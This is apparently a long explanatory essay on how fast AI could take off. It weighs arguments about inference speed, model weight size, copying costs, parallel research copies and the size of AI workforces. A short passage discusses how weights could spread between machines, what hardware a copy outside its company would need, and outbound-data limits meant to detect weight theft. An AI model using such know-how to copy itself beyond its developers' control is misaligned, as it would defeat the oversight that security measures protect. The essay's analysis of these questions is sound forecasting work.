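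Another reader pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. That suggests gradual progress. But someone else noted that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. So an algorithm that evolved gradually won't necessarily be reinvented gradually, though engineers who understood the engine would probably build a crude one first.

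In 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He thought a takeoff lasting six months to a few years was more likely. Assuming AGI arrives before 2035, he gave about a 65 percent chance that language models would be the main route to it, or at least to fully automated AI research.

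### How Byrnes's view has fared

Coding agents improved greatly after the essay appeared. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes said he was somewhat surprised by how much language models could do, but he kept his main conclusion. He asks people to imagine millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years, with no new training data. He doubts they would build up science and technology as humanity did. A model can work out a new idea and keep it in its text, but he thinks it can't keep adding good new knowledge to its weights and building on it.

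Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning does little to change this. He cites research in which the correct answers a model found after reinforcement learning usually also appeared within a thousand attempts by the same model before it. He counts this as about ten bits of improvement, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000. He says the original training on text contributes much more. He adds that researchers outside the leading companies may not know those companies' best methods.

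The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make this low estimate of reinforcement learning harder to defend, but they don't settle the dispute about open-ended knowledge, because proofs are unusually easy to check. Byrnes compares language models with the people who invented mathematics without proof-checking software.

Byrnes has changed how he describes his position. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he says that "plateau" was a poor choice of word. He compares language models to the chess program Stockfish, which keeps getting better though no one expects it to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always lacking abilities that matter more. This claim is clearer but harder to test, because success at an individual task doesn't refute it unless Byrnes says in advance that the task requires the missing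 abilities.

Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research tools, like search engines, looks weaker. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. If a brain-like design exists, language models may well help find it. His scenario would then be close to the speed argument, in which the most important thing a language model produces is the AI that replaces it.

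### How long a new paradigm might take

People sometimes treat the need for a new kind of AI as a reason not to worry yet. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that this doesn't follow. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if t years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least s more years is:

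chance = t / (t + s)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of waiting at least nine more years for something equally important is therefore 9/18, or 50 percent, and the chance of waiting at least three more is 9/12, or 75 percent. The chance of a breakthrough within three years is thus 25 percent. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years.

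The formula is a rough guide, since it uses a single interval and depends on which discoveries count as breakthroughs. But it shows that someone confident of a long wait needs a reason beyond the failings of language models. Alexander adds that the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, which should make the next discovery come sooner.

A new paradigm might also spread faster than the last one. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres, so they could quickly train a promising new design at full size. Alexander expects them to stay with language models as long as scaling works, then spend a few confused months trying the alternatives before progress continues at about the same rate.

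Byrnes would dispute the last step because he expects the new design to need far less computation and to improve much more suddenly. There is also little historical support for assuming a constant rate. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which nearly half of the families barely became more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. A new kind of AI could fall into either group.

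### Where the sides part

Evidence against one of these views may leave the others untouched. If a single copy can't think much faster than a person, the speed argument fails, but a company could still run millions of copies. If language models can never learn continually, that counts against them and makes Byrnes's alternative more important. Six questions divide the three views from the sceptics, and often from one another:

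| Question | Workforce view | Speed view | Byrnes's brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does a model think? | Less important if many copies can share the work | Needs to be tens to hundreds of times human speed | Could be a hundred times human speed |
| How easily can someone copy it? | Copies only need to run in the company's own data centres | A few copies may be enough | Very easily, if it fits on a gaming chip |
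| What do the copies cost? | Expert-level copies need to cost about as much as today's models | A company needs to be able to afford very fast copies | Very little |
| Can it learn without forgetting? | Less important if each round trains a new model | Less important if the model soon finds a better design | Yes, as people do |
| How long does a round of improvement take? | Rounds need to get shorter, or achieve more each time | Experiments must not hold up the thinking for long | Perhaps a couple of weeks of training |
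| Who controls it? | A company that wants faster progress | Whoever owns the fast chips | Possibly any of tens of thousands of groups |

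## How fast a language model can think

A language model writes one token at a time, and every token requires a pass through a very large network. Sceptics conclude that a single copy is too slow to outpace people, however many copies its owner can run. The speed argument holds only if one copy can think tens or hundreds of times faster than a person.

### The bandwidth ceiling

Because the chips have to read weights from memory for every token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on the speed of a single copy:

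tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For the example model, each token means reading 50 gigabytes. Suppose that eight chips share the work and each reads 8 terabytes a second. Together they read 64 terabytes, or 64,000 gigabytes, a second:

64,000 ÷ 50 = 1,280 tokens per second

If every token used all trillion weights, the ceiling would be only 64 tokens a second. Dividing the weights into blocks and using only a few at a time raises that ceiling, which makes the network's size a much weaker objection.

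The eight chips reach 64 terabytes a second only if they all read at once. A network works through its layers in order, so engineers have to split each layer across all eight chips. If each chip held an eighth of the layers instead, only one chip at a time would work on a given copy's token, and the maximum speed would drop to 160 tokens a second. The other seven chips could serve other users meanwhile, but that wouldn't make any single copy faster.

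Splitting the layers also causes delays, because the chips have to exchange results before they can start on the next layer. At 1,280 tokens a second, each token takes about 0.8 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges add another 0.5 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 780 tokens a second. Extra chips speed up the reading but not the exchanges, so each one helps less than the one before. Long conversations slow the model further, because the chips also have to reread what they stored about earlier tokens for each new one.

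### Why most copies run more slowly

Companies rarely run a model close to its maximum speed, because doing so wastes most of what the chips could produce. Once the chips have read a block of weights, they can use it for many users' tokens with almost no extra reading.

Suppose the same eight chips serve 256 users at once. Together, the users need nearly every block, so the chips read the whole terabyte for each round of tokens, which they can do 64 times a second. Each user's copy now produces 64 tokens a second instead of 1,280. In total, the chips produce about 16,400 tokens a second, nearly 13 times as many as before, so each token costs about a thirteenth as much.

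Customers who want speed pay for that lost output. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was initially 2.5 times as fast. Newer hardware loses less output at high speeds. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB300 system produced 20 times the output of the older H100 chips when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each user received 120.

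### Raising the ceiling

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to store each weight in fewer bytes. At half a byte per weight, the example model would read only 25 gigabytes per token, and its ceiling would double to 2,560 tokens a second. Developers have to check that the less precise weights don't make the model worse.

Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one pass through the large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses together. It keeps those that come before the first mistake, then supplies one token of its own. If the small model guesses four tokens, and each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right, the average yield per pass is:

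1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

The gain is smaller for a single copy of the example model, because neighbouring tokens may use different blocks and the chips then have to read all of those blocks. The gain is larger when the chips serve many users, because they would read nearly every block anyway.

A more expensive solution is to store the weights on the processor chip itself. Most AI chips, including Nvidia's GPUs, keep them in separate memory beside the processor. Cerebras builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so the example model would need at least 23 wafers. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) explains that the weights stay in place while each token's data moves from wafer to wafer. SemiAnalysis reports that machines of this kind reach speeds per user that chips with ordinary external memory cannot.

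A language model also doesn't have to write one token at a time. Mercury 2, a model from Inception Labs, refines several blocks of text at once. According to the web guide *Fastest AI in 2026*, independent tests measured it at 789 to 886 tokens a second. It isn't one of the leading models, so it doesn't show that the method would work for them.

### The fastest models of 2026

In May 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median provider. The test used a private connection, so ordinary customers might get lower speeds.

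In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a similar speed for a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model, produced up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. This was up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard of about 54 tokens a second.

Larger models don't have to be slower if they run on more hardware. Machine-written summaries on the news site SnipVote, under the title *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), report that models with 3 trillion weights, spread over 59 wafers, run at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second.

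OpenAI then achieved a large speed-up without special chips. In October, it released a version of GPT-6 Astra that ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs up to eight times as fast as the standard version, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs them. This is a modest example of AI improving AI without new training, and a faster model can start on the next improvement sooner. But Harris doesn't say how much of the speed-up came from the models' work, and on any given chips, bandwidth eventually limits such improvements.

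People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute and read it at roughly 240. Assuming that a token is on average three-quarters of a word, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2,400 | 16 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 times | 140 times |
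| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 44,000 | 290 times | 180 times |

So even at standard speed, a leading model writes about ten times as fast as a person can read. The objection that language models are too slow is wrong when applied to writing text.

### What the comparison hides

Speech is a poor measure of how fast people think, since much human thought never becomes words. But a language model does much of its work on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists support for these reasoning tokens and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. Writing that many would take about 40 minutes at Sol's standard speed and nearly three minutes at its fastest.

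In the Kimi test, most of the time passed before the answer appeared. Artificial Analysis gave the model a 10,000-token request and received the complete 500-token answer 5.6 seconds later. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer takes only about half a second. The other five seconds were spent mostly on processing the request and on reasoning. The fast hardware still completed the request about 29 times faster than the official Kimi service, which took 163.7 seconds.

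Agents also wait for their tools, and a faster model doesn't make a program run or a web page load any sooner. Er reports that on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the fast version of Sol finished 5.6 times as quickly as the standard version, although it can write up to 14 times as fast.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this gap. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

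overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

In Duraisamy's example, making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole job only about 65 percent faster. The GDPval result fits the formula if writing tokens took up about 88 percent of the original time. In that case, even a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish those tasks less than nine times as fast.

A model can also save time by writing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its coding index. In simulated tests of computer use, OpenAI found that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, and scored higher. Forty minutes is still a long time for a system that writes faster than anyone can read, so work that involves a lot of tool use will speed up much less than the "hundreds of times" in the speed argument.

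### Faster copies or more copies

A company can use the same chips to run a few fast copies of a model or many slow ones. Which is better for research depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, comes down firmly on the side of speed. The paper starts with a model of a person directing AI agents, which makes five assumptions:

- A task consists of E separate decisions, each of which takes a fixed amount of explaining.
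- A constant fraction of them, ν, is novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants.
- The effort of checking the work grows in proportion to the amount of work.
- The person already knows what they want and has to communicate it.
- The agent learns nothing during the task.

Human effort is therefore (ν + c) × E, where c covers checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better agent lowers ν and c, but a task twice as big still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent reduced the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, and effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. The simulations build in the same assumptions, so they test only the algebra, and Liang calls the basic result "essentially bookkeeping".

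Liang then applies the idea to recursive self-improvement. Routine work such as tuning and running tests can be split among many agents, but he thinks new designs depend on a chain of insights that each build on the last. Running more copies would not speed this up, but a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of such thinking in under four days.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the five assumptions. They describe a human bottleneck, and Liang says an AI pursuing its own goals is outside the model's scope. He also regards an agent that learns during a task as the most likely way for the model to fail. The claim that each insight depends on the one before is a separate assumption, and even if it is true, extra copies could shorten the wait for each one. If one copy has a 1 percent chance each week of finding the next idea, it will take 100 weeks on average,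 while 100 copies searching independently will take less than two.

That reply depends on the copies working independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The economist Phil Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says AI teams are much less varied today.

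### Trammell: a ceiling on useful copies

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) offers a more flexible account, based on Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Trammell finds it implausible that technology could advance at any speed given enough researchers. The usual economic models assume this, even though they allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

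He therefore adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", which means whatever allows researchers to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for managing teams of agents is one example. The scarcer of the two quantities sets the limit:

useful research effort = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that can work in parallel)

If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000, the other 950,000 contribute nothing until coordination improves. Improving coordination is also a research problem with the same limits.

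What happens after full automation depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard argument for an intelligence explosion is unaffected. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

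Trammell doesn't know which of these is right, but he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately. He expects this to cause a large one-time jump in the ceiling. He proposes measuring the rest by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

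This is more convincing than Liang's flat claim that copies don't help with insight, because it gives researchers something to measure. It also weakens the historical argument for an explosion. Software may have improved faster than the number of researchers grew, but those researchers were human, and their number never rose as suddenly as the number of AI researchers could.

### What to do with eight chips

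A rough calculation shows what is at stake in the choice between speed and numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research output grows with the number of researchers to the power of λ, and sets λ at 0.75. Doubling the number of researchers then gives about 1.7 times the output. Suppose that doubling a researcher's speed simply doubles the output. The eight chips described above could run one copy at 1,280 tokens a second or 256 copies at 64:

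one fast copy: 1,280 × 1 = 1,280

256 slow copies: 64 × 256^0.75 = 64 × 64 = 4,096

The slow copies do about three times as much research. They lose their advantage only if λ is below about 0.54.

The value of 0.75 comes from work on human researchers and may change. Forethought points out that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided work first. The remaining work would be harder to divide, so λ would fall and speed would become a better use of the chips than more copies. A sensible company would probably use some chips for each. Er gives Cerebras's customers similar advice, recommending fast copies for the few problems that matter most and standard copies for routine tasks done in parallel.

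The workforce view therefore doesn't depend on very fast copies at the start, but it may later. The objection about speed matters most if the copies turn out to be hard to coordinate, and current hardware can already run copies considerably faster if fewer of them run at once.

### Fast thinking and slow experiments

Running a model faster or running more copies of it doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a fixed time. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips.

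Some experiments take less time when models write faster. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast is helping them fit several rounds into a working day. This makes sense if much of the time is spent running a model, or searching and analysing between experiments. But a training run takes just as long when the model that planned it writes faster.

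If each experiment takes 12 hours and depends on the result of the last, a research team can complete at most 730 in a year, even if it spends no time thinking between them. With enough chips, more copies of the model could pursue other lines of research in parallel, but they couldn't speed up this one.

While a 12-hour experiment runs, a model that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do as much thinking as a person does in 1,200 hours, or 150 eight-hour working days. It might use that time to study the previous result and choose a better experiment to run next. If better choices halve the number of experiments needed for a discovery, the discovery comes twice as soon. For it to come 100 times as soon, better choices would have to eliminate 99 of every 100 experiments.

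## How large the weights are, and how hard they are to copy

The weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more, whereas a computer virus may be only a few kilobytes long. Sceptics also argue that this makes a language model too big to spread, but modern networks can move a terabyte without much trouble. Finding a machine that can run the model is harder than copying the weights.

### Weights times bytes

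The size of the file depends on two numbers:

size = number of weights × bytes per weight

A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the file also needs a scaling factor for each small group of weights.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its size is public. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to the model's page, *Kimi K3*. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, says that Qwen3.8, which it released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion per token. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is very close to the example model, with 1 trillion weights and 49 billion used per token, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk',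 a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

| Model | Weights | Used for each token | Size at 2 bytes per weight | Size at half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.8 terabytes | 1.2 terabytes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |

Real files are slightly larger than this. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits, but Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, found that the download was 1.56 terabytes. Roughly half the difference comes from the scaling factors, and the rest presumably comes from weights kept at higher precision.

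OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this by testing how many facts a model has stored, on the theory that a given number of weights can hold only a limited number. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in weights goes with a score about 15 percentage points higher. The estimates are rough because a closed model that scores five points higher for some other reason, such as better training data, will appear more than twice as big as it is.

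### Moving a terabyte

Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so the example model's terabyte is 8,000 gigabits. On a 100-gigabit link, which is common inside data centres, the transfer takes:

8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 seconds

Slower connections take proportionally longer, and real transfers take somewhat longer than these ideal figures:

| Connection | Example model (1 terabyte) | Kimi K3 as published (1.56 terabytes) | Kimi K3 at 2 bytes per weight (5.6 terabytes) |
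|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 2 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours | 5 days |

Inside a data centre, size barely slows copying. Each machine that has the weights can pass them to another, so the number of copies could double every 80 seconds. After ten doublings, or about 13 minutes, 1,024 machines would have the model. Franzen reports that Mistral needed roughly two months and 4,000 chips to train Large 4. A company that has trained one AI researcher can have thousands the same day if it has enough chips, whereas human researchers have to be trained one at a time. The company can also replace all its AI researchers with an improved version almost as quickly.

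The same copy takes hours or days over an ordinary connection. That delay would matter in a FOOM that lasted a day, but hardly at all in one that lasted months. Slow copying also helps with security. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company limits the rate of outbound data partly because the weights are so large, which makes a theft in progress easier to detect and block.

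### Finding a machine that can hold it

To run the model from the file, a machine has to read 50 gigabytes of weights for every token, and it can do this quickly only if the weights are in memory attached to its chips. A computer that read them from a disk at 10 gigabytes a second would take five seconds per token, or write about 17,000 tokens a day. The eight chips in the earlier speed calculation could write that many in 14 seconds.

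Those eight chips are similar to AMD's MI355X, which has about 300 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at 8 terabytes a second. Four MI355Xs could hold the example model, with little room for anything else. Eight have about 2.4 terabytes together, enough for Kimi K3 and a good deal of working space.

Hyperstack notes that the official instructions for running K3 call for at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen B200s, but K3 can also run on older chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could in principle hold the file. Hyperstack used 32, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total, and K3 was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026), but that is for commercial services, which need far more capacity than running one copy does.

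A gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold only about 3 percent of the example model. Someone could connect 32 such chips, but they would exchange data much more slowly than chips designed to work together. Few computers can therefore run a leading model, so that part of the objection about size is correct. But suitable machines are common in AI data centres, and a copy outside its company would need access to one.

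### One loaded copy, many conversations

Because the weights are frozen, AI workers running on the same chips can share one copy of them. Each conversation needs its own memory only for the data stored about its earlier tokens. If the example model runs on eight chips with 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, the weights take up 1 terabyte and leave 1.4 terabytes for conversations. That is enough for 280 conversations at 5 gigabytes each.

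Newman's 140,000 AI researchers would therefore need about 500 loaded copies of the weights, not 140,000.

Developers can run more conversations at once by storing less data about each one. In most language models this data grows with every token, but vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that it stays the same size in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* reports that Qwen3.8, running on eight Nvidia chips, can send a single user 304 tokens a second, or 38 per chip. A setup designed for total output handles up to 4,300 tokens a second per chip, though this figure probably includes the tokens that users send as well as those the model writes.

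Sharing works only while every conversation uses the same weights. If each AI worker updated its own weights as it learned, the chips would also have to store each worker's changes. With 280 completely separate versions of the example model, the weights alone would take 280 terabytes. Continual learning could therefore make size a much bigger problem than it is now, unless the workers pooled what they learned or each changed only a small fraction of the weights.

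### The same ability in fewer weights

The model size needed for a given level of ability has been falling, although the arithmetic so far has treated size as fixed. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives several reasons. Developers found they had been using too many weights and too little text, so they trained smaller models on more data. They also use distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a large one. The small model can end up nearly as good, but somebody has to build the large one first.

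Storing weights at lower precision shrinks the file without removing any of them. Rounding the weights only after training can make a model worse, so Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with rounded weights throughout post-training. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file about four times smaller, but developers can't repeat this many times, because even a weight with only two possible values takes up one bit.

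Better post-training can also make a model more capable at the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a version of K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning. Its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56 to 61 percent, while the number of weights stayed at 2.8 trillion.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured how quickly the required size falls, using a quantity called capability density:

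capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights that a reference model would need to perform equally well. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 10 billion weights that does as well as a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3. A study of open-weight models released since 2023 found that the highest density, measured on five benchmarks, doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model could match one released a year earlier with about a twelfth of the weights. The rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Small models can also look better than they are if developers train them with well-known benchmarks in mind.

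*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a similar rate for reasoning tests, a doubling every 3.5 months, but found no such progress in how many facts a model of a given size can store. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual scores at a given size rose by less than 2 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by about 15 points a year if the reasoning trend also applied to facts.

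*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar case, an open-weight model released in November 2026 with 375 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Kimi K3. On most coding and agent tests, it ranks first or second among the open-weight models in the comparison. It also beats one of the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and both versions on a test of banking tasks. It does worse on expert-level science, and all three closed models in the comparison answer more factual questions correctly. At half a byte per weight, it would take up about 190 gigabytes, so a single MI355X could hold it.

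It is unclear how much the missing knowledge would matter for AI research. An agent can look facts up, and text on a disk is much cheaper to store than weights in fast memory. But a researcher who has to look everything up may miss connections between distant results.

If the trend on reasoning tests continued, then after five halvings, or about a year and a half, a model with a thirty-second of the weights could match the example model's reasoning. Its weights would take up 31 gigabytes, which would just fit on a gaming chip. Byrnes expects AI to run on such a chip only after someone discovers a new kind of algorithm, but ordinary progress with language models could lead to something similar, at least for abilities that don't depend on remembering many facts.

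### Whether the best models keep growing

Developers have used better methods both to make equally capable models smaller and to make better models of the same size. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, from late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, roughly an order of magnitude fewer than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI did not expect the shrinking to continue.

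OpenAI released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but it was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released that summer, did not continue the growth in size. In April 2026, Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* reported an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the number of weights in frontier models had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021. From 2019 to 2021 it had grown more than a hundredfold. Since the leading companies keep their models' sizes secret, the recent figure must rest partly on guesses.

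Developers have not run out of computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, developers would split that growth equally between weights and training text, so each would grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of 5). If Omdia is even roughly right, they have instead put most of the extra compute into more text per weight and more reinforcement learning.

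Open-weight models have recently started growing again. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists 1 trillion weights, with 32 billion used for each token. K3, released a few months later, has almost three times as many weights and uses more than three times as many per token. Moonshot says K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of scale than K2's, but the company still built a larger model.

The best models will therefore probably remain too big for ordinary computers for some time. But a model doesn't have to be the best to do AI research. If a 3-terabyte model could do it today and the required size fell tenfold in a year, a 300-gigabyte model could do it by next December, and two of AMD's chips would hold that model comfortably.

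## What it costs to run many copies

A company can load its model onto a thousand machines in minutes, but it has to pay for those machines for as long as they run. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, sceptics argued that this expense would limit the impact of larger models. OpenAI charged 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3. If the price rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model a thousand times as large would cost $60 for 750 words, roughly what a person might charge to write them. An AI as capable as a person would then change little until engineers made it much cheaper, which could take years.

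Prices did not rise that way. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That is about 4 cents for 750 words, which is less than GPT-3 cost in 2021. Developers didn't make their models a thousand times larger, and most large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

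The 2021 price was also a poor guide to what GPT-3 cost to run. One reader calculated that a copy writing 250 words a minute needed about 2 trillion calculations a second. Hardware that could do 100 trillion a second rented for less than a dollar an hour, so the hardware for an hour of writing cost about 2 cents, or perhaps 20 cents if rented on demand. Customers paid $1.20 for the same output.

Models now write out reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If Astra writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before a 750-word answer, the total cost is $1.24 instead of 4 cents. So the price of AI labour depends heavily on how many tokens the work takes.

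### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens that a day of research takes. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 (10 trillion) tokens a day. For a day of research, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours:

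10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. A day's research might take ten times more or fewer tokens than assumed, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Even the low end is twice the roughly one million Newman estimated in 2023.

The company would need only about 1.8 million copies running at once, not 20 million. A copy that writes 64 tokens a second produces 5.5 million tokens in 24 hours, which counts as eleven days of research. For the example model, 1.8 million simultaneous conversations would take roughly 7,100 of the eight-chip machines described earlier, assuming they run at their ideal speed.

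Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues used its method, so the two estimates are not independent.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day, combining an estimate based on hardware with one based on use. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was also sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that use the models through their own software gives 20 trillion.

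Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make 19 trillion tokens equal to 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour the work takes a person, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Measured by computing power instead, the same chips match only about 100,000 brains, if a brain does 10^15 calculations a second.

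Measuring how much compute models use on real tasks seems better than guessing how much a brain uses. Milkweed also takes this approach in *Compute as People*, and finds that half an hour on one H100 equals about an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 480,000 chips running all day would do the work of 2.9 million people.

A newer estimate, from Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, uses projected memory chip shipments from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many AI chips manufacturers could build. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A company with a tenth of the new chips could run 3 to 17 million agents.

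### Why the real workforce could be much smaller

The 20 million figure assumes that the company stops selling AI. Much of the capacity in these estimates already serves customers, and Epoch AI's second method counts ChatGPT messages. At $10 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, 10 trillion tokens a day would sell for $100 million. A company might give up some of that revenue if it expected its AI researchers to produce something more valuable. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which increases the revenue it would give up.

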